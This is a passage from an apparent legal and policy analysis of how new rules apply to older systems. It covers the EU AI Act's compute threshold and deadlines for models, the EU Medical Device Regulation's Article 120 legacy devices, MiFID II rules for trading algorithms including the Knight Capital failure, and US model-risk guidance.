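where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Suppose a developer releases a model with 100 billion parameters in February 2025, after training it on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2 × 10²⁴.

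| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer, released February 2025, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | | Old model, deadline 2 August 2027 |
| Law firm, January 2026, 1 billion tokens of contracts | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% | Law firm does not become a model provider |
| Rival developer, released March 2026, 4 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 40% | New model, duties apply on release |
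| Original developer, updated March 2026, 4 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Still the old model, deadline 2 August 2027 |

The guidelines do not state the rival's deadline, but it follows from treating the rival as the provider of a model first released in 2026. The original developer could do the same training in the same month and have another seventeen months to comply. This rule makes more sense for models released after August 2025, whose providers must keep their documentation up to date through every change. For older models, it lengthens the transition.

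The rival has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the 4 trillion tokens it added. Nobody has to describe the original 10 trillion tokens until August 2027. If the rival had added 8 trillion tokens, total training compute, including the original training, would have been about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act would have presumed that the new model posed systemic risk.

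The substitute threshold can produce odd results. If a hospital group trains the same model on 100 billion tokens of medical text, it uses 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1 percent of the original compute, which is far below a third. But if the original developer keeps its figures secret and the hospital group cannot estimate them, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP and the group becomes a model provider.

Companies can measure or estimate compute before they start modifying a model, but it is a weaker guide to risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, which may matter more than a long training run on legal texts. Several companies could also modify a model one after another, each using a tenth of the original compute, without any of them clearly becoming responsible for the result. The Commission could still act in such cases, because the legal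 question is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication. But the Commission's FAQ presents the figure more firmly, and most companies will probably rely on that figure. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first and said it might revise its approach.

### Marking synthetic content

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated content in a form software can read, so others can detect where it came from. A provider might put a label in an image file's metadata and hide a watermark in the picture. The original Act gave older generators no extra time, so the duty would have applied to old and new systems from 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, reports that the Commission had proposed giving older generators until 2 February 2027. Lawmakers settled on 2 December 2026.

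There was a practical case for some delay. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 only on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) added that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations into all EU languages were ready.

The extension covers only marking. Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The better reading is that these other duties have applied to old and new systems since August 2026. Article 111 does not exempt older systems from them, and lawmakers would hardly have needed to give older generators until December to comply with the marking duty if Article 50 did not reach older systems anyway.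 Mayer Brown, however, describes the other duties as starting on 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market after that date, which would leave older chatbots out.

Article 111(4) also mentions only systems "placed on the market", whereas the exemption for high-risk systems includes those "put into service", a term that covers systems a company builds for its own use. A broadcaster that had built an image generator for its own staff may therefore not have qualified for the extra four months.

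Many providers had promised to mark their output before the deadline. The European Commission supports a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, and says signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance. Others must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires several layers of marking, and breaching the marking duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

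The European Commission's list (2026) had 103 signatories to the section for providers on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The number of companies with generators to mark is smaller, because firms that sell marking tools can sign the same section. The list is also weak evidence of whether the signatories' older systems were marking their output on 2 December. To find out, someone would have to collect output from those systems and test it for marks, including after ordinary edits such as cropping an image.

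### Deadlines for short-lived products

A deadline is less of a burden on providers that replace their products often. A developer that releases a better model every year may have little reason to keep selling one from early 2025 in August 2027, and can withdraw it instead of making it comply. Owners of coal boilers, by contrast, could profit from an exempt plant for decades. The duties are also easier to meet late than many of the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider can write most of the documentation after release, and one that runs an image generator online can add marks to every customer's output without retraining the model. Many of the high-risk requirements concern how the provider designs the system and selects its data, so meeting them late may require rebuilding the system.

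If a model stays on sale for only two years, a two-year transition is almost a full exemption. Article 111(3) does not specify what happens when a provider withdraws a model before the deadline. The Commission describes a model's life as including its use, so the duties might continue while customers still run copies. Once nobody uses the model, requiring its documentation would serve little purpose. The four-month transition for content generators was short enough for the rules to cover most of the systems people were using at the time.

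Much will also depend on enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. But according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough. That approach works best with large developers that still sell models in the EU and want to stay on good terms with the regulator.

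The 2027 deadline works less well for downloadable models that nobody maintains. If a start-up released a model for free download in 2024 and closed in 2026, thousands of companies might still have copies on their own servers, but the start-up would no longer exist to publish a training summary. The companies using the model do not become its provider by running it or lightly fine-tuning it. If they build it into a product, they may have duties for the product, but they cannot document training data they have never seen.

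Even if the start-up had survived, it might have had few obligations. Providers of models under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, though they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but it has no practical way to delete copies already downloaded. The marking requirement has a similar gap, since someone running an image generator on a home computer can often switch the watermark off or keep using a version that never had one.

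## Older medical devices under the EU's 2017 regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, replaced two directives from the 1990s and has applied since 26 May 2021. It requires manufacturers to provide better clinical evidence than the directives did and to monitor devices more closely once they are on sale. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Manufacturers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. Manufacturers of devices in the higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

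Article 120 lets manufacturers keep selling devices that met the old directives, known as legacy devices, for a limited time. It has a change test, as does the AI Act's exemption for private users of high-risk systems, but that exemption has no end date. Article 120 also imposes some of the new duties immediately.

### How Article 120 works

Most of the current text comes from Regulation (EU) 2023/607, which the European Parliament and Council (2023) adopted in March 2023. To qualify, most devices need a certificate that a notified body issued under the directives on or after 25 May 2017, that was still valid on 26 May 2021 and that has not been withdrawn since. Such a certificate stays valid past its printed expiry date. A certificate that expired before the 2023 amendment took effect counts only if the manufacturer had signed a contract for a new assessment before it expired, or if a national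 authority had granted a derogation or ordered an assessment. Self-certified devices qualify if the manufacturer's declaration dates from before 26 May 2021 and a notified body must now assess the device.

The device must still comply with the old directive, pose no unacceptable risk, and undergo no significant change in its design or intended purpose. By 26 May 2024 the manufacturer also had to set up a quality management system and apply to a notified body for assessment under the new regulation. The manufacturer had until 26 September 2024 to sign a contract with that body. The application could be for a replacement device, so a company can keep selling its old model while the notified body assesses the new one.

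| Legacy device | Original end date | End date now |
|---|---|---|
| Class III, and most class IIb implants | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 |
| Other class IIb, class IIa, and class I devices that are sterile or measure something | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2028 |
| Self-certified devices that now need a notified body | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2028 |

These dates restrict only new sales by the manufacturer, so hospitals can keep using the devices they have. Distributors originally had one more year to clear their stock, but the 2023 amendment removed that limit so that they would not have to throw away safe devices. If a manufacturer delivers a ventilator to a wholesaler in December 2028, the wholesaler can therefore still sell it to a hospital in 2031.

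The old certificate does not exempt the manufacturer from the new rules on monitoring devices in use, reporting serious incidents and registering products. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says the monitoring and reporting duties started on 26 May 2021, when the regulation began to apply. This division is sensible because redesigning an old device or repeating its clinical studies is expensive, whereas a manufacturer can monitor it and report failures without changing it. The reports also help authorities learn sooner which old devices need attention. The AI Act imposes no equivalent duties for exempt high-risk systems.

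### Which software updates end the exemption

Manufacturers have much more detailed guidance on the change test than AI companies do. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the member states under a Commission chair, publishes it as MDCG 2020-3. The guidance is not legally binding. The current version, MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), has flowcharts and a long list of examples, including these for software:

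| Exemption continues | Exemption ends |
|---|---|
| Fixing a bug to restore the original specification | Changing an algorithm in a way that may alter diagnosis or treatment |
| Installing a security update | Adding a medical function that may alter diagnosis or treatment |
| Updating Windows, iOS or Android | Moving to a new operating system, if the device software needs modification |
| Adding a language or changing the layout | Replacing a keyboard with a touchscreen |
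| Adding a printing function | Adding a wireless link to glucose monitors |
| Disabling a feature that does not interact with others | Replacing required user input with a closed-loop algorithm |

The changes on the left preserve the exemption only if they do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The closed-loop example concerns autonomy. If an insulin pump calculates a dose and waits for the patient to confirm it, an update that lets the pump deliver the dose by itself ends the exemption, even if the new version is safer.

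The guidance is less clear about algorithms. According to the text, an algorithm change is significant if it may alter the diagnosis or therapy, but not if it affects only how the device is controlled. In the software flowchart, however, any "change of an algorithm" is significant. The text is probably the better guide, since some of MDCG's own examples of non-significant changes would be significant under the flowchart. Retraining a neural network would usually be significant under either, because new weights can produce a different diagnosis for some patients.

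MDCG also makes an exception for repairs, whereas the change tests for coal boilers and AI systems can discourage them. If a manufacturer discovers a fault and the national authority assesses and accepts the correction, the change does not count as significant, even if it alters the design. A company that finds that its software performs badly on children can therefore fix it and remain exempt. The exception does not cover ordinary improvements, and the notified body may still have to check the correction.

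A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device needs a certificate under the 2017 regulation before it can sell the changed version. Notified bodies may not issue new certificates under the directives or amend old ones. They can only confirm in a letter that a change is not significant and that the old certificate remains valid.

### Rule 11 and self-certified software

Under the old directives, much diagnostic software was class I, and no outside body had to examine it. Rule 11 of the 2017 regulation moved most of it to a higher class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it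 tracks vital signs whose variations could mean immediate danger.

Other software stays in class I, but there is little of it. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy's newsletter, complained that the new class I example in MDCG's guidance on classification was an app that turns selected symbols into speech, for instance for patients with cerebral palsy. The author doubted that this was a medical device and wanted an example closer to the apps that companies sell.

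The transition at first covered only devices with certificates, so makers of self-certified software would have needed a notified body from the first day. Lawmakers extended the transition through a corrigendum, a procedure normally used to correct errors. The law firm Sidley (2020) reported that the corrigendum gave four more years to certain class I devices moving to a higher class, including some software.

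Suppose a company sells a program that analyses photographs of rashes to help family doctors tell eczema from psoriasis. In March 2020 the company declared that the program complied with the old directive as a class I device. Rule 11 now puts it in class IIa or higher. If the company applied to a notified body and signed a contract in time, it can sell the program without a certificate until the end of 2028.

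No notified body has examined the program, so the evidence for its exemption is in the company's own files. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2020) quoted MDCG guidance that the company should record and date each change to its technical documentation. The company must also be able to show that it issued the declaration lawfully before the cut-off date and has made no significant change since.

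The company can install security patches, add a Portuguese version and fix a bug that stops the program from opening some image files. If it retrains the model and the diagnoses change, it needs a certificate for the new version. It also needs one if it adds melanoma to the conditions the program detects, because a new indication extends the intended purpose. Since a missed melanoma can be fatal, Rule 11 could well put that version in class III.

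Lawmakers wrote in the recitals to the 2023 amendment that riskier devices should have shorter transitions, but they gave all self-certified devices until the end of 2028, whatever their new class. A class III program that no outside body has checked can therefore stay on sale a year longer than a class III device that a notified body certified under the old directives.

### Why lawmakers extended the deadlines

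The regulation was due to apply from May 2020. Lawmakers postponed it by a year because of the pandemic but kept the end date of 26 May 2024, which shortened the transition. By late 2022, notified bodies were clearly not going to finish in time. They reported in October that they had received 8,120 applications for certification under the regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Only 36 notified bodies were authorised, and 26 applications for authorisation were pending, three of them at an advanced stage.

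If notified bodies issued all 1,990 certificates after May 2021, they averaged about 117 a month. At that rate, they would have issued roughly 2,200 more by May 2024, leaving about 3,900 of the existing applications undecided, not counting new ones. More notified bodies would have increased the rate, but probably not enough to clear the backlog.

The European Parliament and Council also attributed part of the delay to manufacturers, many of which, especially smaller ones, were not ready to show that they complied. They justified the extension by citing reports from healthcare professionals of an imminent risk of shortages. Their case therefore rested mainly on a forecast, and the recitals contain no count of devices that had already disappeared from hospitals. The forecast was plausible given the backlog, but it is hard to check because the extension removed the deadline that was expected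 to cause the shortages.

Repeated extensions reward companies that wait. A manufacturer that paid for a new certificate by 2022 spent the money years before it needed to, while a competitor that waited gained up to four and a half years. Companies that expect another extension have less reason to prepare, which is Kaplow's general objection to relief from legal change. They have some reason to expect one, because the EU extended the separate deadlines for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, in 2022 and again in 2024. *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023), from ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, warned of new bottlenecks at notified bodies as the later dates approached. It advised companies to move as soon as they could and argued that those with certificates would be better placed to sell worldwide.

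The 2024 application and contract deadlines weaken the objection, because a manufacturer that had done nothing by then lost the extra time. But Article 120 sets no further deadline between the contract and the end date. A company could sign in September 2024, work slowly on the clinical evidence and hope for another extension.

### Legacy devices that contain AI

A medical device's class also determines whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk. In joint guidance with the AI Board, which represents the member states on AI policy, MDCG (2025) explains that an AI device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as every device in class IIa or above does. Ordinary class I software is not high-risk, nor are devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the regulation's in-house exemption. Rule 11 therefore subjects most diagnostic AI to the AI Act's heaviest duties as well.

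The rash program is hard to classify while it remains a legacy device. The guidance suggests that it is already high-risk, because the guidance relies on a device's class under the 2017 regulation. The program's maker could argue that it is not yet high-risk, because the directive under which it is on sale never required a notified body.

If the program is high-risk, the AI Act's cut-off date for AI in products, 2 August 2028, applies to it. The guidance, MDCG 2025-6, gives the older date of August 2027 and counts each copy of a device separately, so every copy sold after the cut-off date would have to comply. Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, adopted a year later, instead exempts further copies of the same model. Manufacturers will probably rely on the recital because it is newer and deals specifically with this exemption.

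The two exemptions end independently. Suppose the company develops a replacement for the rash program. If it gets the device certificate and sells a first copy in July 2028, the replacement is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules despite being new. If a queue at the notified body delays the certificate until November, the replacement must also meet those rules.

The same update can also have different effects under the two laws, because MDCG treats a "substantial modification" under the AI Act as separate from a "significant change" under device law. Switching the rash program to a touchscreen would end its device exemption but might not affect its status under the AI Act. Adding activity logs to satisfy the AI Act should preserve the device exemption, since MDCG disregards changes that other EU laws require as long as they do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

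Newly certified devices that keep learning can change without a new assessment under either law if the notified body accepted the changes in advance. Legacy devices cannot get this advance approval under their old certificates, because notified bodies are not allowed to amend those certificates.

### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the device rules. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. It would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's Annex I that now covers machinery, so the AI requirements would apply to them only through device law.

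RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states adopted their position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing organisations, welcomed parts of that position but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would leave gaps. The association, some of whose members are notified bodies that earn money from these checks, proposed lighter checks only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety.

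Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, and the 2027 and 2028 end dates apply in the meantime. If they move some AI software down to class I, it will no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk as a medical device under the AI Act.

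## Trading algorithms under EU and US financial rules

The EU's revised directive on financial markets, known as MiFID II, began to apply on 3 January 2018 together with detailed rules on algorithmic trading. Both covered algorithms that firms had been running for years. Firms got no extra time for these older algorithms, whereas makers of older medical devices got more than seven years after the EU's new device regulation took effect to certify them again. Of the cases so far, MiFID II comes closest to applying a new rule to old and new systems alike from the first day.

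In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Programs that only pass orders to an exchange do not count. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the rules still apply if a trader has to approve each order before it goes out, because the computer has already chosen the details. A firm therefore cannot take an old system outside the rules by having a person approve its orders.

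### No relief for algorithms already in use

*Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as MiFID II, has one article on transitional relief. That article exempted certain energy derivatives from clearing and risk requirements until January 2021 and does not cover algorithms. The detailed rules on algorithmic trading are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. They all apply from 3 January 2018 and include no clause for systems already in use.

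Firms had time to prepare. A Bank of England document from before the change gives the directive's original start date as 3 January 2017, and a timeline by the law firm Dechert shows that the EU confirmed the delay in 2016. The Commission adopted RTS 6 in July 2016, which gave firms more than seventeen months to adapt their systems. The delay applied to the whole directive, so an algorithm launched in 2010 had to comply on the same day as one launched in late 2017. The AI Act's postponement, by contrast, also enlarged its exemption.

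### What the rules required of old algorithms

Article 17 of the directive sets out the basic duties. According to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a firm's systems must prevent erroneous orders and must not contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must also notify its supervisor that it trades by algorithm, and the supervisor can ask for details of its strategies. RTS 6 turns these duties into specific requirements, some of which depend on when a firm deploys or changes an algorithm.

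| Duty | When it applies | Effect on an old algorithm that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for unintended behaviour and stressed markets | Before deployment or a substantial update | None at first |
| Testing the connection with an exchange | Before deployment or a material update, and when the exchange materially changes its own systems | At the exchange's next material change |
| Cautious limits on orders and positions | Before deployment | None unless the firm deploys it on another market |
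| Kill switch, order limits and live monitoring | Whenever the firm trades | From 3 January 2018 |
| Self-assessment and stress tests | Every year | At the first yearly review |

Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must have a testing method that ensures the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run most of these tests away from its live systems, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. At first, the firm must also limit how many instruments the algorithm trades, how large its orders and positions can be and how many exchanges it uses.

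Under a recital in RTS 6, this controlled deployment should take place whether algorithms are "new or previously have been successfully deployed in another trading venue". A firm therefore cannot argue that an algorithm needs less care in Paris because it has traded without trouble in Frankfurt. Experience is relevant elsewhere in RTS 6, where a firm must consider its own experience when it sets its market and credit risk limits.

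The recital concerns algorithms that a firm is introducing somewhere. If an algorithm had been trading on the same exchange since 2014 and stayed there unchanged, the firm was not introducing it in January 2018, and the rules on deployment did not clearly require the firm to test it as if it were new. To that extent, RTS 6 exempted old algorithms until they changed. The exemption had little effect, however, because other duties applied to every algorithm in use.

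The most urgent requirement was a kill switch, which a firm must be able to use to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately on every exchange to which it is connected. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. It must also block orders that are too large or too far from a set price, limit the number of messages it sends, and monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on.

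A firm can add many of these controls without rewriting the old algorithm by placing them between the algorithm and the exchange, which is far easier than fitting a scrubber to a coal boiler. In 2025 the UK's regulator found that many firms did this, using an internal server to block bad orders before they left the firm.

Every year the firm must also review and validate all its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, and correct any deficiencies. Its risk managers write a report on the review, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. RTS 6 sets no date for the first review, but "annually" most naturally means firms had to complete it within a year. An untested algorithm from 2014 could therefore have run until about January 2019 before anyone validated it under the new rules.

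As part of the review, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. If its peak was 10,000 messages a second, it must test at 20,000. ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward but accepts that simulating the whole life of a trade is harder, so it asks for reasonable assurance there. Because the test looks back only six months, the same firm could pass at 20,000 messages a second even if its systems handled 30,000 during a panic eight months ago.

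Some companies did more than the minimum. Trading Technologies (2017), a software vendor, reported shortly before the rules began that its existing platform had passed tests at 2.5 times the six-month figures. It also planned to supply samples of disorderly markets so that customers could test the algorithms they had built on its software.

### When a change calls for a new test

RTS 6 requires new tests after a "substantial update" or "material change" but defines neither term. For eight years, firms largely had to decide for themselves what these covered. ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 treats them as the same thing, namely any change to an algorithm, system or strategy that "may alter" how it behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. The briefing is not binding, but national supervisors can use it in inspections. It suggests that firms consider retesting after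 changes such as these:

| Type of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | A new way of choosing the price, timing or size of orders |
| Execution | Different order types, or a new way of splitting or routing orders |
| Scope | Use in new markets, instruments or asset classes |
| Risk controls | New limits, alert triggers or kill-switch logic |
| Outside suppliers | A different data feed or software provider |
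| Learning components | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning model |

The list includes retraining, whether or not accuracy shifts, and new uses of unchanged code. How the AI Act's exemption treats these two changes remains uncertain. The list also includes changes outside the algorithm. If a firm buys its price data from a new supplier, the algorithm may behave differently even though nobody has changed it, like the hospital alarm in Schnurr's example.

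The definition of a material change is very wide, since almost any modification "may" alter behaviour. A firm that applied it literally might have to retest after correcting a spelling mistake in an alert. ESMA softens it by calling retesting after the listed changes good practice and by allowing simpler firms to test less. But a broad definition does less damage here than under the AI Act or the Clean Air Act, because a firm that makes a material change has to run some tests and record who approved the change. It does not lose an exemption worth years of compliance costs, so it has less reason to leave a faulty algorithm alone.

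ESMA also warns about changes too small to attract attention. Firms recalibrate algorithms often, and a series of minor adjustments can add up to a material change in output that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm's policy requires a new test when a change exceeds 10 percent, and the firm raises its algorithm's maximum order size by 2 percent each week. No single adjustment triggers a test, but after a year the maximum is 2.8 times as large (1.02⁵² ≈ 2.80).

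The firm can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested, rather than with the previous week's. The cumulative change would then cross the threshold in the fifth week, because 1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104. ESMA does not prescribe a method, and a single number is easier to track than the behaviour of a neural network. For a network, the firm could run the current version and the last tested version on the same historical data and measure how far their orders differ. The yearly review gives the firm a reason to examine an algorithm even if no change has triggered a test. A similar drift can occur when regulators compare each new medical device only with its immediate predecessor.

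RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA recommends that supervisors check how firms deal with it in the yearly review. ESMA also interprets the duty to have knowledgeable compliance staff as requiring firms to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. The AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that AI trading, unlike credit scoring, is not a high-risk use under the Act, so the Act's exemption for high-risk systems already in use does not affect trading systems.

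The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade mainly with their own money apply it. Most had a clear definition of material change, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Some also checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. But more than seven years after the rules took effect, some firms had not clearly documented what they considered material, which makes it hard to show a supervisor that they retested everything they should have.

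The FCA also found that many firms moving an algorithm to a new market put it through the same review and approval as a new one, even after many years of use elsewhere. This is in line with the recital in RTS 6. The review gives no figures for most of its findings, and ten firms are too few to represent the industry. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a later reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA said it had used attestations (formal assurances from a firm) with two of the ten to make sure they improved.

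### Knight Capital

The best-known failure of old trading code happened in August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's software, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change because the function was no longer in use.

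In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or software setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed the update over several days, but one of them missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

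On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, on which it lost more than $460 million.

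From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Later, Knight tried to stop the losses by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

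That attempted fix illustrates misplaced trust in old code. Reverting a failed release is often sensible because the previous version was working the day before, but Power Peg had not run for nine years, and Knight had since changed the software around it. Any record it had built up by 2003 was no longer evidence of how it would behave. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for retesting the code in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter.

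The case is much weaker evidence that old algorithms in daily use are dangerous. An algorithm that has traded every day since 2003 has had its faults exposed, and its owner has had reasons to fix them. Power Peg caused harm only after Knight released new code that reused a flag and missed one server when installing it. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and it criticised Knight for having no control that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have been equally useful against a fault in new code.

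Knight had no exemption either. The SEC's market access rule had applied to its router for a year. Before the rule took effect, Knight had assessed its controls and judged them sufficient. But the assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, and later reviews did not cover unused code. Applying a new rule to old systems achieves little if the firm only documents its existing controls.

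RTS 6 might have limited a similar failure in Europe. Its automatic shutdown after too many repetitions targets this kind of runaway trading, and a working kill switch could have let Knight's technicians stop the orders instead of experimenting while the market was open. The yearly review might still have missed Power Peg, because a firm's list of algorithms could easily omit a function abandoned nine years earlier.

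### US rules for brokers, exchanges and banks

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule took effect in July 2011, except for some requirements that were delayed until the end of November. Like MiFID II, it regulates the firm's controls, so the age of the software behind an order does not matter. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

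Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, applies mainly to exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading platforms. They must keep their important systems reliable and secure, review them every year and report serious problems to the SEC. The regulation covers systems already in use as well as new ones, but it generally does not cover brokers such as Knight.

US banks also use statistical models for purposes such as lending and managing risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the deposit insurer FDIC replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

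The agencies' guidance covers models already in use and has no cut-off date. It describes the inventory that banks commonly keep of models under development or in use, and recommends monitoring whether each model still works as customers, products and markets change. A bank may have to adjust or rebuild a model that no longer works. If a bank wants to use an old model for a new purpose, the agencies advise further analysis of its limits in that setting. ESMA's approach to new markets is similar.

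The guidance is much weaker than RTS 6, however. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. How often a bank validates a model depends on the model and its use. For models that matter little to its business, a bank may only need to identify and monitor them.

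The agencies also excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they considered both new and quickly changing. Grandfathering usually exempts older systems, but this guidance covers a regression model from 2005 and exempts an AI agent that a bank installed last month. Banks are still expected to apply their general risk management to the excluded tools. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

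### Why rules for old algorithms were workable

MiFID II does not exempt older algorithms, largely because it regulates the firm that uses them. EU product law applies according to when a provider placed a system on the market, so it is natural to exempt systems already on sale before a certain date. A trading firm has continuing duties for as long as it trades, and its supervisor knows where to find it. A firm that bought its algorithm from a vendor remains fully responsible for it, even if the vendor has since closed. The firm must understand the software well enough to comply, get the necessary commitments from the vendor or stop using it. This responsibility can be hard to fulfil, as the FCA found that some firms did not understand well how their suppliers had developed the algorithms.

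Old trading software is also easier to test than an old medical device. A firm can replay last year's worst trading day on a separate computer overnight, without recruiting patients or waiting for a notified body. But a replay cannot fully show how other traders would have reacted to the algorithm's orders, so it can miss some of the market effects that the rules are meant to prevent. The FCA also considered some firms' simulations unsophisticated.

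For many firms, the new rules required little that they were not already doing. The trade publication A-Team Insight quoted Will Winzor-Saile, who ran execution analytics at the broker Redburn, as saying that regulators had told firms to test and document their algorithms, which he hoped most already did, and that his own firm had not had to change much. He also complained that nobody had explained what counted as a proper test. His account fits two explanations of the smooth start. Firms may already have been doing what the rules required, or the rules may have been so vague that firms could decide for themselves what compliance meant for their old systems.

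Exchanges made the testing requirements more concrete. Euronext (2017), which runs several European stock exchanges, required members to test each new algorithm and each material change to an existing one. If a member's software caused a problem, Euronext could ask for proof that the current version had passed its connection test and could block the software until it passed. A firm that kept running old, untested software risked losing access to the market, which would immediately cost it money.

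Continuity of service was less of an obstacle than in hospitals. A firm that had to suspend an algorithm in January 2018 might lose money, but its customers could usually trade through another firm. Continuity would have been a stronger concern if many firms had failed to comply at the same time, because algorithmic traders provide much of the liquidity in large markets (the standing offers that let others buy and sell quickly). The long notice period made such widespread non-compliance unlikely.

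The yearly review also removed much of the need for special rules for old systems. Each firm reviews its own algorithms every year, so an old algorithm enters the same cycle as a new one. A one-off inspection of every algorithm before January 2018 would have created a queue like the one at the notified bodies. Firms also replace many algorithms within months, so a transition of several years would have exempted most of them for as long as they were in use.

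Firms don't have to queue for approval because they mostly assess themselves. The FCA found that these self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but some still left out whole parts of RTS 6. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors examined the controls that firms apply before sending orders. Most firms had them, but ESMA reported that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

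## US medical devices cleared by comparison with older ones

The Medical Device Amendments, which became US law on 28 May 1976, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power to review devices before they went on sale, but let manufacturers keep selling devices already on the market. Manufacturers could also sell a new device without full approval if it was "substantially equivalent" to one of these older devices, called its predicate. A manufacturer that takes this route is arguing from precedent, and the FDA must by law consider the argument.

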